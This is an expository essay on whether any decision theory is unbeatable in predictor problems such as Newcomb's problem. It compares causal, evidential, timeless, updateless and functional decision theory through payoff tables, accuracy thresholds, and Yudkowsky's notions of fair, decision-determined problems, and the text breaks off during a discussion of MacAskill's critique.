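# Whether Any Decision Theory Is Unbeatable in Problems with a Predictor

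## Predictors, boxes and decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person or program that makes choices) should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. In most decision problems, the payoffs don't depend on what anyone expects the agent to do. For example, expecting an agent to leave its umbrella at home doesn't make rain more likely. In a predictor problem, something forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs based on that forecast. Many authors call this predictor Omega and describe it as a superintelligence or a visitor from another planet, but the problem only requires a predictor that is usually right.

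Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what a rational agent does in problems with a predictor. They have compared agents by how much money each one ends up with, which raises the question of whether any way of choosing does at least as well as every other in every such problem.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known predictor problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. Nobody can now change the contents.

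| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that Nozick's own version had two opaque boxes and gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. He wrote only of the agent's "enormous confidence" in it. He also ruled out coin-tossing by having the predictor leave the box empty if it foresees that the agent will randomise. Neal (2026) lists other conditions that usually go unstated in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, plays only once, and cares only about the money. The agent also has no reason, from what it knows about itself, to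 think the predictor is more or less reliable in its own case than in anyone else's.

The argument for two-boxing compares the payoffs within each column of the table. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is not. One act dominates another state by state when it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing in this sense because it pays $1,000 more in both states.

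The argument for one-boxing goes along the rows and weighs each payoff by its probability given the choice. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing has 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. (The predictor need not be nearly this good: on Neal's calculation any accuracy above 50.05% favours one-boxing.)

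Dominance reasoning needs no probabilities, but whether an act dominates depends on how one divides up the states. Schmidtz and Wright redraw the table with the columns "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. So dominance reasoning is safe only with states that do not depend on the act. The contents of the box meet this condition if "depend" means "are caused by", but not if it includes correlation, because the choice is correlated with the contents but does not cause them.

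Nozick thought causation was what mattered, and illustrated this with the case of Joe, who knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease whose genes also incline people towards academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but becoming an athlete would be evidence that he is Tom's son and so not at risk. Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to choose athletics for that reason, since nothing Joe does now can change who his father was. He took both boxes in Newcomb's problem for a similar reason, though with misgivings. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, quotes him challenging one-boxers to say what justifies treating Newcomb's problem differently from Joe's case.

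### Acts, policies and theories

An act is one thing an agent does on one occasion, such as taking both boxes. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each problem it may face. "Always take one box" is a fixed policy, because the agent makes the same choice whatever the predictor does. "Take one box if the predictor rewards one-boxing, and otherwise take both" is a conditional policy. A decision theory is a more general rule that takes a description of a decision problem and returns the permitted choice or choices, so anyone who follows a theory through a series of problems ends up with a policy. Two people can reach the same policy from different theories, and they would then earn the same in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor fills the box according to the choice it foresees, not the reasoning behind it.

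Under **causal decision theory** (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the value of an act A as U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K). Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does, and its probability P(K) is the same for every act. In Newcomb's problem there are two hypotheses, "the box is full" and "the box is empty". If the agent gives "full" a probability p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes whatever p is. A good predictor typically foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

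Under **evidential decision theory** (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome given that it performs that act. The value of an act is V(A) = Σ P(S | A) u(A, S), where S ranges over states of the world, whose probabilities are conditional on the act. This gives the values computed above, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so an EDT agent takes one box. Informally, the agent does whatever it would be gladdest to learn it had done. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that an agent already certain it will take both boxes has no probabilities conditional on taking one, and so it takes both.

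**Timeless decision theory** (TDT) is Yudkowsky's answer to Nozick's challenge. A TDT agent regards its decision as the output of a computation that may also be running elsewhere, for instance in the predictor's model of the agent. Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* explains that a single logical fact, what the agent's algorithm outputs, underlies both the prediction and the choice. The agent includes this fact in its model of the situation and chooses as if it were determining it, so it takes one box. The same reasoning does not apply to Joe's parentage, because Stu's genes do not compute Joe's decision. Yudkowsky has a preliminary argument that even a CDT agent should notice the difference. If such an agent had the chance before the predictor examined it, it would bind itself to one-boxing, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would have no reason to bind itself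 to give up a habit that merely correlates with a gene.

**Updateless decision theory** (UDT) began with Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a UDT agent uses its prior beliefs to score whole mappings from observations to acts (policies within a single problem), rather than asking which act is best given what it now knows. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) sets this out as an algorithm that computes the expected utility of implementing each mapping, finds the best one, and looks up the act it gives for the observation actually received. In Newcomb's problem there is nothing informative to observe, and the best mapping is to take one box. The method makes more of a difference when both boxes are transparent and the predictor supplies the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind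 on seeing both boxes full. When both are full, CDT and EDT agents take both, but a UDT agent leaves the $1,000 because the mapping that includes this act was the best one before it looked.

Yudkowsky and Soares later set out **functional decision theory** (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would give the best outcome. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but the answers agree if both work properly, and a competent prediction is tied to the agent's choice in the same way. An FDT agent therefore one-boxes, using the same figures as an EDT agent, but it ignores correlations that do not pass through its decision function. The theory's weak point is identifying which correlations do. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no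 general method for this, and in their formal version someone has to supply a graph of the dependencies.

### How a predictor can work

The setup so far doesn't specify how the predictor makes accurate predictions. The predictor's method affects what an agent can infer about the box and, on some views, which choice is rational.

The most ordinary method of prediction is statistical. The predictor records what earlier agents did, sorts the agents into categories, and forecasts that a new agent will do what most of its category did. Neal thinks a determined experimenter could set this up today, with predictions that are far from perfect but accurate enough for CDT and EDT to disagree, and he argues that two-boxing is then correct. Statistical prediction can easily spoil the problem, though. He discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy.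 She is, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the contents, and CDT and EDT no longer conflict.

A predictor can also run a copy of the agent, present the copy with the boxes and see what it does. If the agent is deterministic and the copy is exact, the forecast cannot be wrong. Neal holds that only such a simulation could predict people almost perfectly, and that it may be impossible with any technology. If a faithful simulation of a person is itself conscious, an agent deliberating over the boxes cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal argues that, given this uncertainty, CDT also favours taking one box.

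David Lewis's *Prisoners Dilemma* (1979) describes two prisoners who can each take a visible $1,000. A prisoner who declines it gains nothing by doing so, but the other prisoner then receives a million dollars in an opaque box. If the prisoners think alike, each one's choice serves as a forecast of the other's, so the copy need not be a simulation or the predictor a separate character.

The third method is proof. If the agent is a program and the predictor has its source code, then "this agent takes one box" is a mathematical statement, and the predictor can look for a proof of it without running the program. Yudkowsky and Soares have an informal version of this in mind when they say that a predictor able to follow the argument for one-boxing will have no trouble predicting an FDT agent. Unlike a simulation, a search for proofs may find nothing even though the agent does go on to choose,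 so the problem has to specify what the predictor does in that case. But an agent and a predictor can each search for proofs about the other, up to some fixed length, and then stop, whereas neither would finish if each tried to run a complete copy of the other.

### One agent for every problem

To ask whether an agent is unbeatable, one needs to know what beating it would be. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim that one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance. His own measure is the average result if somebody imposed a theory on a whole population. A simpler one, close to what most of the arguments about predictors assume, is what an agent earns on average in a given problem. An agent is strictly disadvantaged if it earns less than some other agent or procedure earns in the same problem.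 (Whether earning less is a mark against an agent's rationality is itself in dispute.)

By this measure CDT loses to EDT in Newcomb's problem but beats it in the smoking lesion problem. That problem imagines a world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and almost always gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, and so gives up $1,000 without making cancer any less likely. Philosophers have refined EDT so that its followers smoke, but those followers then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Neither theory wins in both problems, but an agent that one-boxes and smokes would, and Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT to do this. A third theory could therefore still win everywhere, even though CDT and EDT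 each lose to the other in one problem.

In any one problem with a finite list of possible payoffs, some agent gets the largest payoff that any agent can get. It does not follow that one agent does best in every problem, just as every race can have a winner without any runner winning them all.

A reversed version of Newcomb's problem makes a start on showing this. The predictor now puts the million in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take both boxes. With a predictor that is always right, the earnings are:

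| Policy | Ordinary problem | Reversed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Always take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take one box in the ordinary problem, both in the reversed one | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The conditional policy is best in both problems, and neither fixed policy is. It therefore dominates each fixed policy across the pair, meaning that it earns at least as much in every problem of the class and more in at least one. So far, an agent only has to pay attention to which problem it is in to do best.

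The conditional policy also fails on a different pair of problems. In each, the agent chooses whether to accept an extra $1,000, and the predictor first works out what this agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb problem. The predictor then pays a million dollars to agents who would take one box there in the first problem, and to agents who would take both in the second. Some agent achieves the maximum of $1,001,000 in each problem, but no deterministic agent achieves it in both, even if it knows which problem it faces. Whichever choice it would make in the ordinary problem, it gets at most $1,000 in one of the pair.

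One could reasonably object that these predictors reward agents for what they would do in a problem they aren't facing, and that losing to them doesn't count against an agent. That is a reason to reject such problems as unfair tests, but it doesn't show a flaw in the logic. Anyone who hopes for an unbeatable decision theory therefore has to say which predictor problems count, and then find an agent that earns at least as much as every other agent in each of them.

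## When one-boxing beats other fixed policies

Agents with fixed policies are the simplest candidates for being unbeatable, and their exact earnings are easy to work out. Newcomb's problem usually offers two choices, but an agent could also take only the transparent box, which holds $1,000. This small-box policy earns as much as two-boxing when the predictor is perfect, and a different predictor can make it the best of the three, even though an agent that takes the transparent box could take the opaque one too and lose nothing by it.

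### Two kinds of dominance

The argument for two-boxing relies on state-by-state dominance, which is a relation between acts. To test for it, one holds the state of the world fixed and compares the acts' payoffs.

One policy dominates another across a class of problems if it earns at least as much in every problem and more in at least one. What a policy earns depends partly on how the predictor responds to it, so the opaque box can be full for one policy and empty for another.

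These relations can give opposite rankings. In a class that contains only Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is always right, one-boxing earns $1,000,000 and two-boxing earns $1,000, so one-boxing dominates two-boxing across the class. Two-boxing still dominates one-boxing state by state, because that relation compares what the two acts would pay with the same contents in the box. The comparison across problems is between a one-boxer who finds a million dollars in the box and a two-boxer who finds it empty.

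Researchers who study learning agents use a formal version of the second relation. Let V(π, ν) be the expected reward of policy π in environment ν. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls π Pareto optimal in a set of environments if no other policy π′ has V(π′, ν) ≥ V(π, ν) for every ν in the set and V(π′, ν) > V(π, ν) for at least one. In other words, no other policy dominates π. Pareto optimality is much weaker than being unbeatable. Suppose a policy earns $2 in each of two problems, one rival earns $3 in the first and nothing in the second, and another rival earns nothing in the first and $3 in the second. Neither rival dominates the policy, but each beats it in one problem.

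State-by-state dominance has well-known failures. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe an extortionist who will smash a moviegoer's windshield, costing her $1,000, unless she pays him $10. If the states are "broken" and "unbroken", not paying is $10 better in both, but she should obviously pay. What they call causal dominance allows only states the agent knows it cannot causally influence. It doesn't recommend refusing to pay the extortionist, but it still favours two-boxing.

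Spencer and Wells think that even causal dominance can mislead. In their example, an agent presses a white or a black button and receives the contents of the matching box. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expects the agent not to choose and left the other empty. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5, whichever button the agent presses and whatever the boxes contain. But the predictor is right 90% of the time about right-handed presses and only 50% of the time about left-handed ones. An agent that always uses its right hand therefore averages 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, while one that always uses its left averages $50. Spencer and Wells hold that a rational agent uses its left hand. They still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so they do not think that the higher-earning policy is always the rational one.

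### How accurate the predictor must be

Let p be the probability that the predictor is right about whether the agent will take only the opaque box. It puts in the million if it expects this and leaves the box empty otherwise. (Treating the forecast as a yes-or-no question avoids having to say what happens when the predictor mistakes a two-boxer for someone who wants only the small box.) The expected payoffs are then:

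- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Two-boxing: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000 = $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − p)
- Small box only: $1,000

If the predictor's accuracy is p, one-boxing beats two-boxing when 1,000,000p > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, or p > 0.5005. At exactly 0.5005, each policy earns $500,500 on average. One-boxing beats the small-box policy when 1,000,000p > 1,000, or p > 0.001. Two-boxing beats the small-box policy when p < 1, because the predictor will sometimes leave a million in the opaque box by mistake. When p = 1, the two policies tie at $1,000.

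| Accuracy p | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Small box only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The threshold is close to one half because the visible $1,000 is small compared with the million. If the transparent box holds T and the opaque box can hold M, the same algebra gives p > 1/2 + T/(2M). Neal notes that some authors make the larger prize only ten times the smaller one, which raises the threshold to 0.55. With equal prizes, the threshold would be 1, so one-boxing could never pay more on average.

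Nozick expected people to disagree about the problem only if the predictor was almost certain to be right. He presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. But one-boxing earns $199,000 more on average at that accuracy, and Neal suspects that many people would take one box.

The University of Toronto's *Newcomb's paradox*, an exercise with a worked solution, derives the first two formulas without assuming anything about the predictor's method. Because the player has no idea how the predictor decides, the solution starts by giving each forecast a probability of one half. The forecast matches the choice with probability p, so the solution multiplies the probability of the matching forecast by p and that of the other by 1 − p. It then divides both by their total so that they add up to one. The halves cancel, leaving p and 1 − p.

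The starting probabilities cancel only because they are equal. Suppose the player began with a 10% chance that the predictor had forecast one-boxing, and p was 0.9. For a one-boxer, a correct prediction would get a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.9 × 0.1, so the chance of getting the million would be 50% rather than 90%. The formulas are safe to use only if p is the predictor's accuracy among agents who make the choice in question.

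The predictor's accuracy might also differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. If it is right about a fraction p₁ of one-boxers and p₂ of two-boxers, one-boxing earns more only when p₁ + p₂ > 1.001. A predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody has p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, so the sum is just below this threshold. In a population where 99% of people take one box, it would be right 99% of the time, but two-boxers would get $1,001,000 and one-boxers $1,000,000. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected in 1975 that a high overall success rate therefore does not settle what to do. Neal replies that it is natural to require the same accuracy for both groups, since the problem is about the predictor's skill and not about how many people take one box.

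Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, claim that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant. They think the usual story combines two different games. In one, the agent sets the probability of each choice, and the predictor sets the probability of each forecast given the choice, so one-boxing is best if the predictor is perfect. In the other, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast outright, and the agent chooses independently of it, so two-boxing is best. They prove that, for any accuracy above one half, the two descriptions cannot both hold unless the agent is certain to make one particular choice.

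An agent with a fixed policy is certain to make one choice, so it falls under their exception. They agree that such an agent does better to take one box if the predictor is perfect. Their claim about accuracy concerns the conflict between the games, which arises whether the predictor is good or mediocre. Accuracy still determines which fixed policy earns more. Even in the game that favours one-boxing, two-boxing earns more once p drops below 0.5005.

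### Four predictors

These calculations assume a predictor that tries to reward one-boxing, with more or less success. To see how the fixed policies compare more widely, consider four predictors:

- The **perfect predictor** fills the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and it is always right.
- The **coin-flipper** fills the opaque box if a fair coin lands heads, and ignores the agent.
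- The **inverse predictor** is the one from the reversed problem, which fills the opaque box only if it expects two-boxing. It is also always right.
- The **small-box predictor** always leaves the opaque box empty. It adds $1,000,000 to the $1,000 in the small box only if it expects the agent to take the small box alone, and it is always right.

The payoffs below are derived from these definitions, not taken from a published result. The coin-flipper payoffs are averages. The conditional policy in the last row gets the highest payoff in each column by taking the opaque box with the perfect predictor, both boxes with the coin-flipper and the inverse predictor, and only the small box with the small-box predictor.

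| Policy | Perfect predictor | Coin-flipper | Inverse predictor | Small-box predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Always take both boxes | $1,000 | $501,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Always take only the small box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Conditional policy | $1,000,000 | $501,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |

For the three fixed policies, the first three columns repeat the rows for p = 1, p = 0.5 and p = 0 in the earlier table. A predictor that is always right but rewards the opposite choice gives these policies the same payoffs as an ordinary predictor that is always wrong. The small-box predictor matches no value of p, because it moves the million to the other box.

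Without the small-box predictor, two-boxing dominates the small-box policy, because the two tie with the perfect predictor and two-boxing earns far more with the coin-flipper and the inverse predictor. Two-boxing no longer dominates once the small-box predictor is added, because the small-box policy earns a thousand times as much as two-boxing with that predictor. Whether one policy dominates another across problems therefore depends on which problems are in the class.

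No fixed policy dominates another across all four problems. One-boxing loses to two-boxing in every problem except the one with the perfect predictor, where it earns $999,000 more. It beats the small-box policy with the perfect predictor and the coin-flipper, and loses to it in the other two problems. The conditional policy dominates all three fixed policies, because it never earns less than any of them and earns more than each in at least two problems.

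The small-box predictor also separates the two kinds of dominance in an unusual way. By the time the agent chooses, the opaque box is empty and the small box holds either $1,000 or $1,001,000. In each of these states, taking both boxes pays exactly as much as taking the small box alone. A CDT agent that knows the setup is therefore indifferent between them, and how it breaks the tie decides whether it leaves with $1,000 or $1,001,000. If the predictor always left a single dollar in the opaque box, taking both would be better by a dollar in each state. CDT would then require it, and the agent would earn $1,001 where the small-box policy earns $1,001,000. (The million here depends on the agent's own choice. A predictor could also favour the small box by simulating some other decision theory, which is a different construction.)

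EDT and FDT agents that know which predictor they face follow the conditional policy. An EDT agent maximises the expected payoff given its choice, which is what each entry for a fixed policy shows. An FDT agent makes the same choices because each forecast that matters in these problems depends on the output of its decision function. CDT agents get the best result with the coin-flipper and the inverse predictor but only $1,000 with the perfect predictor. With the small-box predictor, their result depends on how they break a tie.

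An agent that cannot tell which predictor it faces cannot use the conditional policy. Suppose it knows only that it faces the perfect predictor with probability q and the inverse one otherwise. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000q, and two-boxing is worth $1,000q + $1,001,000(1 − q), or $1,001,000 − $1,000,000q. These are the earlier formulas with q in place of p, so one-boxing is again better when q is above 0.5005. For an agent with a fixed policy, this uncertainty is equivalent to facing one predictor of limited accuracy.

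Ranking fixed policies by their total winnings depends on how often the agent meets each predictor. If it meets each predictor once, two-boxing leads with $1,504,000, followed by one-boxing with $1,500,000 and the small-box policy with $1,004,000. If it meets the perfect predictor twice and the others once, one-boxing leads by $995,000. But a policy that dominates another across problems has at least as large a total however often each problem comes up.

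*Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, a forum post, uses a total of this kind against FDT. It pairs Newcomb's problem with an "Inverse Newcomb's Problem", in which the predictor fills the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes in the standard problem. A CDT agent earns $1,000 in the standard problem and $1,001,000 in the inverse, or $1,002,000 in total. An FDT agent earns $1,000,000 and $1,000, or $1,001,000 in total. The post concludes that CDT is ahead by $1,000 if the two problems are equally likely.

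The inverse predictor in the table forecasts the choice in the problem at hand, so the conditional policy can win the million from both it and the perfect predictor. No policy can do that with the post's version. The totals also depend on which problems one adds. One commenter proposed a third problem, also different from Newcomb's, in which the predictor pays agents who would take one box in the standard problem. Together with the standard problem, this gives an FDT agent $2,001,000 and a CDT agent $2,000. The post's defence is that each kind of predictor is equally likely, but it gives no evidence of how often anyone would meet either.

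### Unbeatable on a single problem

The conditional policy dominates every fixed policy in the table, but in each column it ties with one of them. An agent that just follows a card reading "take only the opaque box" earns $1,000,000 from the perfect predictor, the same as the most sophisticated agent. No agent can earn $1,001,000 from this predictor, because it would have to take both boxes after the predictor expected it to take one, and the predictor is never wrong.

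The same holds for any problem where the payoff depends only on the agent's choice and on a forecast of that choice. Each available choice has an expected payoff that takes the predictor's response into account. No decision theory can outperform a fixed policy of always making a choice with the highest expected payoff on that problem, because every other agent must pick from the same choices and gets the corresponding expected payoff.

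Sometimes the best fixed policy is to take a small guaranteed payoff. Spencer and Wells describe a predictor they call the Frustrater. The agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the Frustrater expects the agent to take one of the boxes, it puts $100 in the other, and if it expects the agent to take the envelope, it puts $50 in each box. With a perfect Frustrater, always taking A or always taking B earns nothing, and always taking the envelope earns $40. CDT never recommends the envelope, because the boxes contain $100 between them whatever the prediction was. Their causal expected values therefore add to $100, so at least one of them must be $50 or more. Every CDT agent would therefore earn less on this problem than an agent that took the envelope out of caution.

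Suppose the predictor is right with probability r, and whenever it is wrong about someone who takes a box, it expected them to take the other box. Taking a box then earns $100(1 − r) on average, so taking the envelope is the better policy only if r is above 0.6.

A fixed policy can also fit a problem by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that picks the act whose name comes first alphabetically. They introduce it to discuss predictors that reward a way of reasoning, but it is also a fixed policy as long as the names of the acts stay the same. If the options are "both boxes", "opaque box" and "small box", the rule takes both boxes and is unbeatable with the inverse predictor. If "both boxes" is renamed "two boxes", the rule takes the opaque box and is unbeatable with the perfect predictor. Alphabetical order has nothing to do with how the predictor works, so we can learn very little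 about a rule from its result on one problem.

Agents that randomise complicate the claim that some fixed policy is always unbeatable on a single problem. Neal mentions counting a forecast of one-boxing as correct if the agent takes one box with a probability of at least one half. If the predictor can detect that probability and fills the opaque box whenever it is at least one half, an agent that takes one box 51% of the time will always find the million, and will also collect the extra $1,000 the other 49% of the time. It averages $1,000,490, more than any fixed choice earns. Nozick's rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for agents who randomise removes this advantage. So does a version that Neal attributes to Scott Aaronson, in which the predictor fills the box with the same probability r that the agent has of taking one box. The agent then averages $1,000,000r + $1,000(1 − r),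 which is highest when r = 1, so always taking one box is unbeatable again.

Learning agents can also be beaten by policies that happen to fit one problem. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* studies a policy designed to do well on average across many possible environments. A policy based on a better estimate of the true environment outperforms it there. The more general policy is still Pareto optimal across the whole set, so no tailored policy can match it in every environment and beat it in at least one.

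This is a modest achievement if the set of environments is large. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in a sufficiently broad class of environments, including policies that seem foolish. Suppose some policy dominated a foolish one. The two must act differently after some history of observations and actions. One can then construct an environment that reproduces this history, gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent next does what the foolish policy does, and gives no reward from then on otherwise. The foolish policy gets more reward in that environment, so the other policy does not dominate it.

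The conditional policy in the table can dominate the fixed policies because the agent knows which predictor it faces before it chooses. In the proof, an agent knows only the history, and environments with the same history can reward opposite choices.

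## Which predictor problems are fair tests

The conditional policy did best with all four predictors because each either ignored the agent or responded to the choice the agent was about to make. A predictor could respond to something else, such as the agent's source code or its reasons for choosing, and the agent can then lose no matter what it chooses. Unless we limit what predictors may respond to, we can make any rule win or lose by inventing a suitable predictor. We can therefore judge rules by their agents' earnings only on problems that are fair in some sense, and much of the dispute about Newcomb's problem is over whether it is fair.

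### Rewarding a way of thinking

An agent that always picks the alphabetically first option will usually choose badly. But Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that offers box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000, and will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses alphabetically. The superintelligence monitors the agent's thoughts, so taking box A after working out that this would save the child doesn't count as choosing alphabetically. In a milder version, box A is opaque and contains a million dollars only if a predictor expects the agent to choose alphabetically. Agents that choose alphabetically then reliably do better than agents that maximise expected utility.

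Yudkowsky does not conclude that choosing alphabetically is more rational. A program that could rewrite itself would save the daughter by adding an exception to its code for this one choice, and he would think less of a decision theory that ruled this out. That is a reason to give in to this particular threat, but not a reason to choose alphabetically in any other case.

The same trick works against TDT. In the Discrimination problem, the transparent box always holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if the predictor detects that the agent is running TDT, and otherwise it holds $1,000,000. The agent's choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes, so CDT, EDT and TDT agents all take both. The TDT agent leaves with $1,000 and the others with $1,001,000. A predictor that discriminated against CDT would produce the opposite result. A critic in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*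 imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reply points out that one can invent such a world for any theory.

Yudkowsky considers a problem fair if he would count an agent's poor result on it against the agent's rationality. He adds conditions to settle which problems qualify. The agent must foresee the loss, and it must lose systematically rather than through bad luck, since a lottery winner may still have been foolish to buy the ticket.

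Even these conditions are too weak. In Yudkowsky's variant of the smoking lesion problem, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclines them to chew gum, which gives some protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. A carrier who chews gum is more likely to die than an abstainer without the gene, and she can predict this, but chewing is still the better choice. Her disadvantage comes from her genes, so it gives her no reason to wish for a different decision theory.

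### What the payoff may depend on

Yudkowsky's solution is to look at a problem's mechanism, meaning the procedure that works out what each agent gets, and ask which facts about the agent it uses. One can arrange problems on a scale, with each row of this table allowing everything in the rows above it:

| The payoff may depend on | Example | Is some agent unbeatable on all such problems? |
|---|---|---|
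| The act the agent takes | One button pays $1,000 and another $10,000 | Yes, a CDT agent, according to Yudkowsky |
| A prediction of that act | Newcomb's problem | Yes, if it knows the mechanism, according to Yudkowsky |
| What the agent would do in other problems | A million dollars for anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem | No |
| The agent's code | The Discrimination problem | No |

Yudkowsky calls a problem **action-determined** if its mechanism uses no fact about the agent except acts it has already performed. A problem is **decision-determined** if its mechanism uses no fact about the agent except its "decision-type", which is what it chooses in some decision it faces during the problem. Newcomb's problem uses the decision-type twice, first when the predictor fills the box and again when the agent takes one box or both, so it is decision-determined but not action-determined.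 Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, because one can replace "the act it performed" with "the sort of choice it makes".

A problem can be decision-determined even if its mechanism involves chance. If the predictor fills the box for one-boxers with 90% probability, two one-boxers may leave with different amounts, but they faced the same odds.

Even if everyone who made the same choice in the past got the same payoff, the problem may not be decision-determined. Yudkowsky describes two vaccines, A and B. Everyone who has taken A was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken B was ill for a month. But only people with one of two genotypes have ever tried B. People with the other genotype would have been ill for a day if they had taken it. The record makes it look as if the choice of vaccine alone determines the outcome, but the outcome also depends on genotype.

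Nozick's rule against coin-tossing makes his original version of Newcomb's problem fail Yudkowsky's test. An agent that takes one box because the coin landed heads does worse than one that takes it after reflection. (One could avoid this verdict by counting the probabilities of a randomised choice as part of what the agent chooses.)

Yudkowsky's definition requires that the agent definitely face any decision the mechanism uses. Read literally, this excludes the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the million depends on what the agent would do on seeing both full. An agent that would take both finds one box empty, so it never faces the decision on which its payoff depended. His later wiki entry *Fair problem class* (2017) is broader and lets payoffs depend on an agent's "choices and policies" but not directly on its algorithm. A policy covers what the agent would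 do on seeing full boxes, even if it never sees them. The formal counterpart of this idea is an extensional problem, in which agents that act alike get the same outcome.

Neither wording allows a predictor to pay agents for their choices in a separate problem. For example, both rule out a game in which the predictor fines everyone who would accept $100 in some unrelated situation. Yudkowsky and Soares say CDT would do badly in such a game, but that this would be no evidence against it. The Discrimination problem goes further, because the predictor may pay two agents differently even if they would make the same choice in every problem.

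### What the theories claim to win

Yudkowsky constructs an agent, Gloria, to show that an agent could be unbeatable on decision-determined problems. By definition, each such problem has a fixed mapping from decision-types to outcomes, or to probabilities of outcomes, that is the same for every agent. Gloria knows this mapping, calculates the expected utility of each decision-type, and makes the choice that corresponds to the highest. Any other agent must have one of the same decision-types, so its expected utility can't be higher than hers.

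The proof is short because Gloria's definition already includes most of what it needs. She is defined only for problems whose mechanism she fully knows, and Yudkowsky does not say that she is rational. He claims that a TDT agent with this knowledge would choose as Gloria does, and that TDT agrees with CDT on action-determined problems. He adds that a CDT agent who expected to face some unknown predictor problem, and could bind herself beforehand, would resolve to do whatever Gloria would do.

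Saying that Gloria knows the mapping assumes more than it seems to, because if a predictor sets the payoffs by simulating her, she can't know the mapping without already knowing what she will choose.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious about FDT. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They claim that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT in all fair problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate, but they offer no proof. They say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem on which a rival outperforms FDT, and that if fairness can be formalised satisfactorily, there may be a general-purpose theory that matches or beats every rival on fair problems. In a footnote, they acknowledge one obstacle, a predictor that penalises anyone who acts as a copy of an FDT agent does. This is intuitively unfair to FDT, even though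 the penalty depends only on how the agent acts.

### Predictors that read a trait

Many ways of predicting a choice don't involve examining the decision. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. A predictor that knew only an agent's nationality could then do better than chance.

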